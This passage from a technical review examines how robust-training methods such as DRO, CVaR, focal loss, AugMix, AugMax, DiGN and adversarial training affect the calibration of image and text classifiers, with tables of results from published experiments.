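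An experiment by Yang, Zhang and colleagues in *Change is Hard* (2023) fits this explanation. They split each network into the layers that extract features and the final classifier, and balanced the groups or classes while training only one of the two parts. Some of the data had *spurious correlations*, where something irrelevant, such as the background, is correlated with the label in training but not in the test. On these data, balancing the classifier improved accuracy in the worst group by 8.1%, whereas balancing the feature layers lowered it by 0.3%. With unequal class sizes, the gain was 11.9% and the loss 0.2%. Reweighting should have less effect on the feature layers because they hold most of the network's capacity to memorize.

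Selecting the examples with the largest losses may reduce a network's confidence on the training set. In some of Kawaguchi and Lu's experiments with ordered SGD, the networks had a higher average training loss than ordinarily trained networks, although their test error was lower. This would happen if selection left the networks less confident on easy examples than ordinary training does.

### Mislabelled examples

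An example with a wrong label usually has a large loss, so methods that select by loss keep selecting it. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested how much this matters on COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, with 5,049 training examples. They trained small two-layer networks with the average loss, with CVaR and with a related form of DRO. Both DRO methods had lower accuracy than training with the average loss, and their accuracy fluctuated during training.

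Zhai and colleagues then trained an ordinary network, removed the 200 examples with the largest losses, and repeated this until 1,000 examples were gone. On the remaining data, both DRO methods became accurate and stable. Randomly flipping 20% of the remaining labels made ordinary training only slightly worse, but again made the DRO methods much worse and less stable.

They conclude that outliers cause the instability. The derivation suggests that if similar people often have different outcomes, CVaR pushes predictions towards 1/2, where even a small update can change the predicted class. Removing the examples with the largest losses would remove many minority labels and so move predictions away from 1/2, while flipping labels would put minority labels back. If so, ordinary ambiguity would do the same damage as wrong labels, because selecting examples by loss cannot distinguish the two.

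Their remedy, DORO, discards the small fraction ε of each batch with the largest losses, then applies CVaR or another form of DRO to the rest. In the 80% example with α = 0.5, discarding the top 10% removes half of the negative examples and raises the prediction from 0.60 to 0.78, close to the true value. Discarding the top 20% removes all of them and raises the prediction to 1, which would be overconfident if the negative labels were genuine. DORO can therefore leave the model underconfident or overconfident, depending on whether ε is smaller or larger than the real share of wrong labels.

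Wrong labels do not always cause harm. Wang and colleagues gave random wrong labels to 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained five networks on different fractions of each batch. Training on only the hardest half gave 85.4% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 83.8% for the whole batch. They argue that wrong labels produce erratic losses, while examples from underrepresented groups have consistently large losses, so wrong labels do not dominate the selection for long. The number of classes may also matter, because with ten classes random errors are spread over many alternatives and the right label remains by far the most common one even in the hardest half.

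### Focal loss

*Focal loss* emphasizes hard examples gradually instead of using a cut-off. It multiplies the logarithmic loss by a factor that shrinks as the network gives the correct class a higher probability $p$:

$$L_{\text{focal}} = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p.$$

With γ = 0, this is the ordinary loss. With γ = 2, the factor is 0.81 when the correct class gets a probability of 0.1, and 0.01 when it gets 0.9.

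The focal loss factor also changes which prediction minimizes the loss. For inputs that are positive 80% of the time, the best prediction is 0.8 with the ordinary loss, 0.69 with γ = 1, 0.63 with γ = 2 and 0.56 with γ = 5. Even a perfectly trained model would therefore be underconfident. Focal loss lowers all confidences, whereas CVaR limits only the highest ones. The more likely class still gets the higher predicted probability. For two classes, this distortion can in theory be reversed. With γ = 2, for example, an output of 0.63 always corresponds to a true probability of 0.8.

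The distortion may be useful in practice because it can offset overconfidence. As with label smoothing, whether it offsets too little or too much depends on the data.

### Measured calibration error

Yang and colleagues compared 20 training methods on 12 data sets with different kinds of subpopulation shift. They used pretrained ResNets for almost all the image data, the language model BERT for most of the text and a small network for clinical notes. For each method they tried 16 random combinations of training settings, kept the best one and trained three networks with it. The table gives the average ECE in percent for ten of the data sets, with settings chosen for the highest accuracy in the worst group.

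| Data set and task | Average loss | Group DRO | CVaR | Just Train Twice | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | 12.9 | 9.1 | 8.2 | 9.0 | 6.9 |
| CelebA: attribute of a face | 3.3 | 8.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| MetaShift: cat or dog | 6.3 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| ImageNetBG: objects on swapped backgrounds | 5.8 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| NICO++: objects in new settings | 10.4 | 8.7 | 7.9 | 10.2 | 4.8 |
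| CivilComments: toxic comments | 8.1 | 12.2 | 32.9 | 10.2 | 6.7 |
| MultiNLI: relation between two sentences | 8.1 | 9.8 | 41.4 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| MIMIC-CXR: disease on chest X-rays | 3.4 | 4.7 | 7.8 | 3.4 | 10.1 |
| MIMICNotes: death in hospital | 2.1 | 22.2 | 4.2 | 27.5 | 8.1 |
| CXRMultisite: pneumonia on chest X-rays | 0.3 | 29.3 | 0.9 | 6.4 | 11.5 |

CVaR's calibration errors on CivilComments and MultiNLI look like the collapse that the derivation predicts. On CivilComments, accuracy was 83.5% and ECE was 32.9%. If the network was underconfident throughout, its mean confidence was 50.6%, close to the 50% minimum for two classes. Overconfidence alone cannot explain the ECE, because mean confidence would have to be 116%. On MultiNLI, accuracy was 75.1%, and assuming underconfidence throughout again gives a mean confidence of 33.7%, close to the 33.3% minimum for three classes.

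The collapse on CivilComments affected confidence far more than the ranking of comments. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the scores separate toxic comments from harmless ones, was 89.8% with CVaR and 90.0% with average-loss training. A temperature below 1 could therefore correct much of the miscalibration. On MultiNLI, the network also lost accuracy, which temperature scaling cannot restore.

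CVaR did not cause this damage on the other data sets. One reason may be that Yang and colleagues tuned α separately for each data set, between 0.01 and 1. Another may be that the data sets differ in how ambiguous their labels are. If 1% of labels conflict with those of similar inputs, an α of 0.5 caps confidence at 0.98, which is hardly noticeable, but an α of 0.05 caps it at 0.8.

Group DRO and Just Train Twice did the most damage where one class was rare. In MIMICNotes, where about one patient in ten died, Group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group from 18.7% to 72.6%, but overall accuracy fell from 91.1% to 76.1% and ECE rose to 22.2%. This is what one would expect of a network trained as if deaths were much more common than they are, since it would overestimate patients' risk of death.

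Average-loss training on CXRMultisite produced the lowest ECE in the table, but the network is useless because it classifies practically every patient as healthy. This gave it 98.3% accuracy, and its confidence matched that accuracy almost perfectly.

On Waterbirds, MetaShift, ImageNetBG and NICO++, all four alternatives had a lower ECE than average-loss training, though some of the differences are tiny. ImageNetBG and NICO++ show the effect of a shift most clearly because their test images contain backgrounds or combinations of object and setting that are missing from the training data. On both, accuracy stayed within 1.3 points of that of the network trained on average loss, so most of the improvement must come from confidence that matches accuracy more closely. This is consistent with a moderate loss of confidence offsetting the overconfidence caused by the shift, but ECE alone does not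 show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident.

Focal loss had a lower ECE than average-loss training on seven of the ten data sets. On the other three, all medical, the network trained on the average loss was already well calibrated, with an ECE of 3.4% or less. On CXRMultisite, the network trained with focal loss was also right 98.3% of the time but had an ECE of 11.5%. Overconfidence can account for at most 1.7 points of that error, because confidence cannot exceed 100%, so the rest is underconfidence. Focal loss thus seems to reduce overconfidence but to make networks underconfident when they would otherwise be well calibrated.

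The best-calibrated network can also differ from the one with the highest worst-group accuracy. When the stopping point for training was chosen by lowest ECE, worst-group accuracy was on average 17.9 points lower than at the best possible stopping point across all 12 data sets. When it was chosen by worst-class accuracy, the gap was only 2.4 points.

### Ensembles trained on different fractions of the data

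CreDRO, a method by Wang and colleagues, makes the members of an ensemble differ by training each network on a different fraction of each batch, from the half with the largest losses to the whole batch. With five networks and batches of 128, the networks train on the 64, 80, 96, 112 and 128 examples with the largest losses. For each class, the members' lowest and highest probabilities form an interval, and a wide interval means high uncertainty. Together the intervals define a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions that are all considered plausible.

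ECE needs a single probability, so Wang and colleagues averaged the members' predictions. On clean CIFAR-10 images, an ensemble of 20 networks trained this way had an ECE of 0.0038 and an accuracy of 96.4%, compared with 0.0051 and 95.7% for an ordinary deep ensemble. Training on hard examples therefore did not cause noticeable underconfidence. This is consistent with the theory, because clean CIFAR-10 images have few conflicting labels, every member trained on at least half of each batch, and networks of this size can fit nearly all of the training data.

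However, the comparison does not show that selecting hard examples improved calibration. One of the 20 CreDRO members used the whole batch, as in ordinary training. Yet every CreDRO member, including this one, had an accuracy of at least 95.2%, while no member of the ordinary ensemble exceeded 94.5%. Something other than selection must have helped the CreDRO networks, and it may have lowered their ECE too.

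Wang and colleagues tested how well CreDRO's uncertainty separates clean images from corrupted ones. On CIFAR-10-C, it did so better than that of two other DRO-trained ensembles. On CIFAR-100-C, it did better than one of them, but they could not compute the other's uncertainty because its probability intervals were too narrow. They also trained networks to recognize tumours in tissue images from three hospitals and tested them on images from two others with different scanners. With the most uncertain predictions excluded, CreDRO was more accurate on the remaining images than an ordinary deep ensemble. Both tests use uncertainty only to rank images. A network could do well on them even if every confidence were 20 percentage points too high or too low, so they do not establish that CreDRO's probabilities stay calibrated under shift.

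## Training on perturbed images with AugMix and its worst-case variants

*Data augmentation* trains the network on altered copies of the training images, such as mirrored or rotated ones, which keep the original label. Selecting hard examples, by contrast, only changes how much each image counts. Hendrycks and colleagues designed one augmentation method, AugMix, for corruptions that do not appear in training. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it cut both the error rate and the RMS calibration error by more than half.

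AugMix alters images at random. Two later methods, MaxUp and AugMax, choose the alterations that give the highest loss. This usually makes networks somewhat more accurate, but in the one direct comparison AugMax left them clearly underconfident on clean images.

### How AugMix builds a training image

AugMix works on one image at a time:

1. Draw three operations at random from a short list: rotating, shearing or shifting the image, reducing the number of colour levels, inverting the bright pixels, equalizing the brightness histogram and stretching the contrast. The strength is random where it can vary, so a rotation might be by 2° or by −15°.
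2. Apply only the first operation, the first two in sequence, or all three, with equal probability. The result is one *chain*.
3. Build two more chains in the same way, each starting from the original image.
4. Draw three weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ that add up to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution, and average the three results pixel by pixel.
5. Draw a number $m$ between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution, and blend the average with the original:

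$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x).$$

With the default settings, all combinations of weights are equally likely, and so are all values of $m$. On average, half of the final image comes from the original and a sixth from each chain. The blending is meant to keep the image recognizable. Many operations in a row can make a photograph stop looking like its class, whereas averaging short chains adds variety while staying closer to the original.

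AugMix takes its operations from AutoAugment, an earlier method that searches for the most useful combination of alterations. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the operations that overlap with the ImageNet-C corruptions: contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout, which blanks out a square of the image. They did not add noise or blur.

AugMix's training operations still partly overlap with the test corruptions. Stretching the contrast and equalizing the histogram both change contrast, and an average of shifted copies looks a little like motion blur. AugMix's largest gains on ImageNet-C were on these two corruptions. As a percentage of the error of AlexNet, an older network, the error fell from 79% to 58% on contrast and from 84% to 66% on motion blur. But it also fell from 79% to 65% on Gaussian noise, which no AugMix operation adds, so overlap cannot explain all of the improvement.

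### The Jensen-Shannon consistency loss

Most augmentation methods train the network to give the altered image the original label. AugMix applies the classification loss only to the original image. It then makes two altered copies and adds a penalty if the network's predictions for the three images differ. If $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the predicted probabilities for the original and the two copies, and $M$ is their average, the penalty is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

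$$\text{JS} = \tfrac13\bigl[\text{KL}(p_0\,\|\,M) + \text{KL}(p_1\,\|\,M) + \text{KL}(p_2\,\|\,M)\bigr], \qquad \text{KL}(p\,\|\,M) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{M_k}.$$

The full loss is $L(p_0, y) + \lambda\,\text{JS}$. The divergence is zero when the three predictions agree, and it has an upper limit, so one badly distorted copy cannot dominate training. Using two copies worked better than using one, and a third improved results little.

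Suppose there are two classes and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.95 on the original image, and 0.80 and 0.50 on the two copies. The average is 0.75 and the divergence is 0.098. With the usual $\lambda$ of 12, the penalty is 1.18, while the classification loss on the original is only 0.05, so training mostly pushes the network to make its predictions agree.

AugMix's consistency loss can limit the network's confidence. If the network cannot give the correct class a probability above 0.80 on either copy, the total loss is lowest when the probability on the original is about 0.86, whereas the classification loss alone would push it towards 1. This effect disappears if the network learns to classify the copies with full confidence too, because both parts of the loss are then zero. How much AugMix lowers confidence thus depends on how hard the copies are to classify.

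### Calibration on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C

Hendrycks and colleagues trained four kinds of convolutional network: an all-convolutional network, a DenseNet, a Wide ResNet and a ResNeXt. The table gives averages over the four, in percent. Mixup blends two images and their labels.

| Training | RMS calibration error, clean | RMS calibration error, corrupted | Error rate, clean | Error rate, corrupted |
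|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.7 | 23.0 | 5.4 | 29.0 |
| AutoAugment, without overlapping operations | 4.6 | 17.4 | 5.0 | 26.0 |
| Mixup | 13.9 | 11.4 | 5.2 | 23.5 |
| Adversarial training | 11.0 | 11.9 | 17.3 | 27.2 |
| AugMix | 3.6 | 8.5 | 5.1 | 12.5 |

Mixup and adversarial training seem to halve the calibration error if it is measured only on corrupted images. But on clean images, both have about twice the calibration error of standard training. Mixup's calibration error falls when the images get worse, which would happen if the shift cancelled out underconfidence. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) confirmed in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* that mixup makes networks underconfident on clean CIFAR-100 images.

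AugMix's calibration error is low on clean images as well, so cancellation does not explain its result. The all-convolutional network's clean error was 2.2%, about what a perfectly calibrated network making predictions at 95% confidence would show when measured in bins of 100 predictions. On corrupted images, AugMix had a lower calibration error than standard training for all four networks.

Much of this advantage seems to come from a smaller drop in accuracy. Between clean and corrupted images, the error rate of the standard networks rose by 23.6 points and their RMS calibration error by 17.3. With AugMix, the rises were 7.4 and 4.9 points. In both cases, each extra point of error came with about 0.7 points of calibration error. This comparison is rough because RMS errors don't add linearly, but it suggests that AugMix did little to make confidence fall along with accuracy.

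The ImageNet results look better than that. Hendrycks and colleagues found that AugMix reduced a ResNet-50's error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%. On ImageNet-C, the RMS calibration error with ensembles and AugMix stayed nearly steady as the corruptions grew more severe, although the networks made more mistakes. Confidence must therefore have fallen by roughly as much as accuracy, unless the networks were underconfident at low severities and overconfident by a similar amount at high ones.

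### Which part of AugMix improves calibration

AugMix combines random operations, blending and the consistency loss. Hendrycks and colleagues tested these parts separately on the Wide ResNet:

| Training | Error rate on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% |
| One random chain per image | 17.0% |
| One random chain, with the consistency loss | 14.7% |
| Blended chains, without the consistency loss | 13.1% |
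| Full AugMix | 11.2% |

Every part made the network more accurate. But this test measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show which part improves calibration.

Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *PixMix*, provide indirect evidence about the role of the consistency loss. They trained AugMix without it because it needs at least three times as much memory. On a somewhat larger Wide ResNet, this version reduced the RMS calibration error from 22.7% to 9.4% on CIFAR-10-C and from 31.2% to 18.8% on CIFAR-100-C. In the earlier experiment, the full method reduced it from 27.6% to 8.7% on CIFAR-10-C. Random blends alone may therefore provide most of the benefit on CIFAR-10-C, although the two experiments used different networks and training settings. On ImageNet-C, the version without the consistency loss reduced the calibration error only from 12.0% to 9.2%, which is about twice its error on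 clean images. The full method's steady calibration on ImageNet-C may depend on the consistency loss or on the ensembles.

PixMix blends training images with fractals and with synthetic pictures that strongly activate a network's neurons, keeping the original label. Compared with AugMix without the consistency loss, it lowered the RMS calibration error from 9.4% to 3.7% on CIFAR-10-C and from 9.2% to 6.3% on ImageNet-C. The error rate on CIFAR-10-C fell by less, from 12.4% to 9.5%, so accuracy is unlikely to be the whole reason. RMS calibration error on clean ImageNet images also fell, from 4.5% to 3.6%, so the gain on ImageNet-C did not come from making the network underconfident on clean images. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes, the RMS calibration error was 19.7% with standard training, 13.2% with AugMix and 11.0% with PixMix.

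### AugMix in ensembles

Ensembles lower confidence, so they can worsen the calibration of a network that is already underconfident. Wen and colleagues found that this happens with mixup but not with AugMix, and they attribute the difference to mixup's softening of the labels, which AugMix does not change. Trained with AugMix, their BatchEnsemble of four networks that share most of their weights had an ECE of 1.0% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 2.6% on corrupted ones. On CIFAR-100, its ECE was 3.0% on clean images and 7.1% on corrupted ones. Adding mixup to AugMix made the ensemble underconfident again and raised its ECE on clean images to 1.7% on CIFAR-10 and 4.2% on CIFAR-100.

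*Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) trains each member of an ensemble with a different augmentation and some unaltered images. This improved both calibration and accuracy on clean and shifted data.

### MaxUp: training on the worst of several random copies

Gong, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *MaxUp*, start from any random augmentation and make it harder in a simple way:

1. Make *m* altered copies of each image in the batch.
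2. Compute the loss of every copy.
3. Update the network on the copy with the highest loss and ignore the others.

MaxUp uses every training image, unlike top-*k* selection. It only picks the worst of a few random changes, whereas adversarial training follows the gradient to find a damaging one.

For small Gaussian noise, choosing the worst copy amounts to a penalty on how steeply the loss changes around the image. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and let $z_1, \dots, z_m$ be random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel. To a first approximation,

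$$L(x + z_i) \approx L(x) + g \cdot z_i.$$

The term $g \cdot z_i$ is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma\|g\|$. The expected loss of the worst copy is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_i L(x + z_i)\Bigr] \approx L(x) + \sigma\, e_m \|g\|,$$

where $e_m$ is the expected value of the largest of *m* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one copy, 0.56 for two, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten, and for large *m* it grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log m}$. If training averaged the loss over the copies instead, the gradient term would vanish, because the noise is zero on average.

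This penalty could move confidence in either direction. With two classes, $\|g\|$ equals $(1-p)$ times the norm of the gradient of the difference between the two scores, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. Training can reduce the penalty by making the scores change more slowly around the image, which tends to limit confidence, or by raising $p$. If the scores change equally fast, the penalty at $p = 0.99$ is a tenth of the penalty at $p = 0.90$.

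MaxUp made networks more accurate on clean images. Together with Cutout, it raised the accuracy of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 73.6% to 75.3% with 4 copies of each image, but only to 74.4% with 20. On ImageNet, MaxUp added 0.3 points to the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained with CutMix, which pastes patches of one image into another. It also lengthened each pass through the data from 3.6 hours to 5.2.

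Gong and colleagues measured robustness by certified accuracy, the share of images on which a classifier is provably right for every change up to a given size, called the radius. At a small radius of 0.25 on CIFAR-10, MaxUp with Gaussian noise reached 74%, ordinary noise augmentation 60%, and a method based on adversarial training 74%. At the largest radius, 2.75, MaxUp reached 15%, noise augmentation 4%, and the adversarial method 12%. They did not test calibration or accuracy on the standard corruptions, so MaxUp's effect on calibration under shift is unknown.

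### AugMax: searching for the hardest blend

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *AugMax*, apply the worst-case idea to AugMix. AugMax draws the operations, their strengths and the lengths of the chains at random, as AugMix does. It then searches for the blending weights that give the highest loss:

$$\max_{m,\,w} \; L\bigl(f(x_{m,w}),\, y\bigr), \qquad 0 \le m \le 1, \quad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1,$$

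where $f$ is the network and $x_{m,w}$ is the blend. The search starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them a little in the direction that raises the loss. It stops as soon as the network misclassifies the blend, or after ten steps (five on ImageNet). Training then minimizes the average classification loss on the original and the hardest blend, plus a Jensen-Shannon penalty on the predictions for the original, an ordinary AugMix image and the hardest blend.

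Because the hard blends vary so much, Wang and colleagues also introduced a normalization layer, DuBIN, which keeps separate statistics for clean and altered images and normalizes part of the network's internal signals one image at a time.

Accuracy on corrupted images rose in every comparison, though sometimes only slightly.

| Network and test set | Standard | AugMix | AugMax with DuBIN |
|---|---|---|---|
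| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10-C | 74.8% | 89.5% | 90.4% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10-C | 73.7% | 89.0% | 90.7% |
| ResNeXt, CIFAR-10-C | 71.7% | 89.1% | 92.1% |
| ResNeXt, CIFAR-100-C | 47.8% | 65.4% | 68.9% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-C | 30.9% | 34.6% | 35.0% |

Part of the gain comes from the new normalization layer, DuBIN. When Wang and colleagues used it in the Wide ResNet but kept AugMix's random blends, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 89.0% to 89.7%. Choosing the hardest blends added another 0.9 points.

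Making more of the process adversarial than AugMax does lowered accuracy. On CIFAR-100-C, a ResNet-18 reached 62.7% with AugMix and 64.0% with AugMax. When Wang and colleagues chose the worst-case strengths for the operations and left the blending random, accuracy fell to 56.9%. When they chose both the strengths and the blend to be hard, and added a stronger attack that warps the image, it fell to 38.7%, below the 48.5% of standard training. Hard blends thus help only if the operations remain varied. The AugMax search adds fairly little training time. An epoch on ImageNet took about 1.5 times as long as with AugMix, compared with about 10 times for adversarial training.

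### Hard blends make networks underconfident

Wang and colleagues did not measure calibration. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis (2021) measured it for AugMax in *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, while testing their own method, DiGN, which trains on noisy images. The table gives the RMS calibration error in percent for a ResNet-18, on clean images and averaged over all corruptions. Tiny ImageNet contains ImageNet-style photographs of 64 × 64 pixels.

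| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Tiny ImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.5 | 17.1 | 8.5 | 20.1 | 10.3 | 25.1 |
| AugMix | 1.5 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| AugMax | 10.8 | 8.1 | 17.2 | 13.3 | 19.1 | 5.6 |
| DiGN | 5.2 | 9.5 | 6.5 | 10.1 | 9.7 | 19.8 |
| DiGN with AugMix | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 6.4 | 4.7 |

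On clean images from all three data sets, networks trained with AugMax were underconfident and worse calibrated than networks with standard training. Their calibration improved under corruption, where they were still underconfident. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis also computed an overconfidence error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. For AugMax on both CIFAR data sets, it was zero on both clean and noisy images.

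This fits how the consistency loss behaves. AugMax searches for blends that the network misclassifies, so the network's confidence on them stays low, and the loss also lowers its confidence on the original image somewhat. The effect is much weaker with AugMix's random blends, which are mostly easier to classify.

Cancellation does not seem to be the only reason why AugMax is better calibrated than AugMix on some shifted data. On clean CIFAR-100 images, the AugMax network had an accuracy of 75.5% and an ECE of 15.3%. Since it was never overconfident, its mean confidence must have been about 60%. The same calculation gives about 48% on noisy images, so its confidence fell by 12 points while its accuracy fell by 19. AugMix lost the same amount of accuracy, but if it was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence fell only from about 78% to 73%. Confidence therefore followed accuracy more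 closely with AugMax, although it started too low. Temperature scaling on clean images before the comparison would separate the two effects, but Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis did not report such a test.

The size of the underconfidence may also depend on the settings. They gave the consistency loss a weight of 12, whereas Wang and colleagues used 10 on CIFAR-10 and 1 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Their AugMax network was also slightly less accurate than AugMix on CIFAR-10-C, while Wang and colleagues found AugMax more accurate.

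### DiGN: adding Gaussian noise to AugMix

AugMix can leave networks badly calibrated on noisy images. On CIFAR-100, the AugMix ResNet-18 had an RMS calibration error of 17.4% on noise, compared with 9.8% over all corruptions. With a wider ResNet, AugMix raised accuracy on noisy CIFAR-100 images from 39.2% to 58.8% but barely reduced calibration error, from 21.6% to 20.8%.

DiGN addresses this gap. It draws a noise level $\sigma$ at random between 0 and a maximum $\sigma_{\max}$, adds Gaussian noise $\delta$ of that strength to the image and penalizes any change in the prediction:

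$$L(p(x), y) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\sigma,\delta}\bigl[\text{KL}\bigl(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\bigr)\bigr].$$

Varying the noise level keeps the network from memorizing one particular strength. For small noise, Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis show that the expected divergence is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_{\max}^2}{6} \sum_k p_k \,\|\nabla_x \log p_k\|^2.$$

Like MaxUp, DiGN penalizes predictions that change quickly around a training image, but its penalty uses squared gradients and does not depend on the label.

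An ablation by Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis gives direct evidence that a consistency loss can improve calibration. Training on noisy CIFAR-100 images with the ordinary classification loss gave an RMS calibration error of 11.9% on clean images and 12.3% on noisy ones. Training on the same noisy images with the consistency loss reduced these errors to 6.5% and 9.0%, and raised accuracy on clean images from 67.8% to 72.8%.

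DiGN alone was worse calibrated than AugMix over all corruptions, but the two together did better than either alone with the ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100-C, adding DiGN to AugMix cut the RMS calibration error from 9.8% to 2.7% and raised accuracy from 64.8% to 67.8%. With the wider ResNet, it cut the error from 10.1% to 4.6%. With a DenseNet, however, it raised the error from 2.7% to 5.5% on corrupted CIFAR-100 images and from 4.6% to 9.4% on clean ones.

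The noise corruptions are also a less demanding test of DiGN than they appear. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis left Gaussian noise out of the evaluation, but they chose DiGN's settings to give high accuracy on the shot, impulse and speckle noise that remained. Hendrycks and colleagues warn in the PixMix paper that noise augmentation can nearly overlap with the test corruptions, so they compare such methods separately. The benefit almost disappeared at higher resolution. On ten ImageNet classes at 224 × 224 pixels, DiGN without AugMix reduced a ResNet-50's RMS calibration error under corruption only from 39.1% to 37.8%.

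### Related tests from 2025 and 2026

The closest recent results are for methods related to AugMix. *AGVBench* (2026) tests augmentation methods on images of veins, which some security systems use to identify people. Methods that alter a single image, as AugMix does, could lower the ECE below that of a plain classifier, and AutoAugment lowered it to 1.9%. All the methods based on mixup raised the ECE, and many made the classifier overconfident, whereas mixup had made networks underconfident on CIFAR-100.

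*Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) reports an ECE of 20.8% on CIFAR-10-C for NoisyMix, a recent mixup-based augmentation method designed for robustness. Training with such a method can still leave a network badly calibrated on corrupted images.

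## Adversarial training and softer labels for hard examples

AugMax picks the most damaging blend of altered images, while adversarial training searches for the most damaging change among those too small for people to notice. In tests on corrupted CIFAR images, adversarially trained networks had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than ordinary networks, but their ECE was usually higher on clean images. The calibration error on clean images seems to have two causes. Weak attacks leave networks overconfident, which softer labels can correct, but strong attacks leave them underconfident, which softer labels would probably make worse.

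### How adversarial training affects confidence

Adversarial training minimizes the average loss after the worst allowed change to each training image. In the experiments below, the usual limit is that no pixel value changes by more than $\epsilon$. Finding the exact worst change is impractical for a deep network, so researchers usually approximate it with *projected gradient descent* (PGD):

1. Compute how the loss changes with each pixel.
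2. Move every pixel by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move any pixel that has changed by more than $\epsilon$ back to the limit.
4. Repeat, for example ten times, and train the network on the result.

A simple linear classifier shows why adversarial training can lower confidence everywhere. Suppose there are two classes and the difference between their scores is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights $w$. If an attack can change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, it can reduce the correct class's lead by up to $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Larger weights increase the lead, but they also increase this reduction.

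Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct class a logit lead of 2 on 80% of the images and 0.5 on the rest, and an attack reduces every lead by 1. Training can multiply the leads and the reduction by a common factor $c$. Without attacks, a larger $c$ always lowers the loss, so confidence approaches 100%. With attacks, the leads before scaling are 1 and −0.5, and a large $c$ makes the classifier confidently wrong on a fifth of the images. The average loss under attack is lowest when $c$ is about 2.3. Clean images then get confidences of 99% and 76%, although the classifier is right on all of them. If the attack reduces every lead by 1.5 instead, the best factor is about 1.1 and the clean confidences drop to 89% and 63%, so confidence falls even on the 80% of images that the attack cannot flip.

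Deep networks can escape this limit by memorizing the attacked training images. *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization* (Zhang, Backes and Zhang, 2023) compared a network at the end of adversarial training with the same network at the point in training when it was most robust. By the end, its predictions on attacked CIFAR-10 training images had concentrated on the correct class, but its accuracy on attacked test images had fallen. Long training can therefore raise confidence again, at least on attacks like those in the training data.

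### Easily attacked images are the most overconfident

Attacks can also show where an ordinary network is badly calibrated. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) searched for the smallest change to each test image that would alter the predicted class. They ranked the images by the size of that change and split them into ten equal groups. They did this for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and a larger ResNet on ImageNet.

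Accuracy and confidence rose with robustness, and confidence exceeded accuracy in every group. ECE was close to zero for the images hardest to attack and generally grew as images became easier to attack. ImageNet was a partial exception, because its most easily attacked group was fairly well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's larger training set reduced overfitting. Predictions on easily attacked images also varied more between separately trained networks.

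An image that is easy to attack lies close to the boundary between two classes, where confidence should be low. Its distance to the boundary is roughly the predicted class's lead in score over the runner-up, divided by how steeply that lead changes around the image. With two classes, a lead of 3 gives 95% confidence regardless of steepness, but if the lead changes by 10 per unit of distance, the boundary is only 0.3 units away. High confidence on an easily attacked image is therefore a sign that the scores change steeply, which the penalties in MaxUp and DiGN also discourage.

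### AR-AdaLS: softer labels for easily attacked images

The method that Qin and colleagues built on this finding is called adversarial robustness based adaptive label smoothing (AR-AdaLS). It trains on the original images and uses attacks only to sort them:

1. Attack an ordinary network of the same design, and sort the training images into ten equal groups by how large a change they withstand. Sort a held-out validation set in the same way.
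2. Start with a label confidence of 100% in every group.
3. After each pass through the training data, measure the network's mean confidence and accuracy in each validation group.
4. Update the label confidence $q_r$ of training group $r$:

$$q_r \leftarrow q_r - \alpha\,(\text{conf}_r - \text{acc}_r).$$

5. Keep $q_r$ between chance level and 1, and spread the remainder evenly over the other classes.

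Suppose the network's mean confidence in one validation group is 85%, but its accuracy there is only 70%. With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1, the label confidence in the matching training group drops by 1.5 percentage points. It keeps dropping after each pass until the gap closes. Grouping the training images by confidence instead would not work well, because a large network is close to 100% confident on almost all of them.

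The table gives the mean ECE in percent on corrupted images. The ensembles have five members.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 16.7 | 10.7 |
| Label smoothing, same for all images | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| Adaptive smoothing, same for all images | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| AR-AdaLS | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 6.5 | 4.2 |
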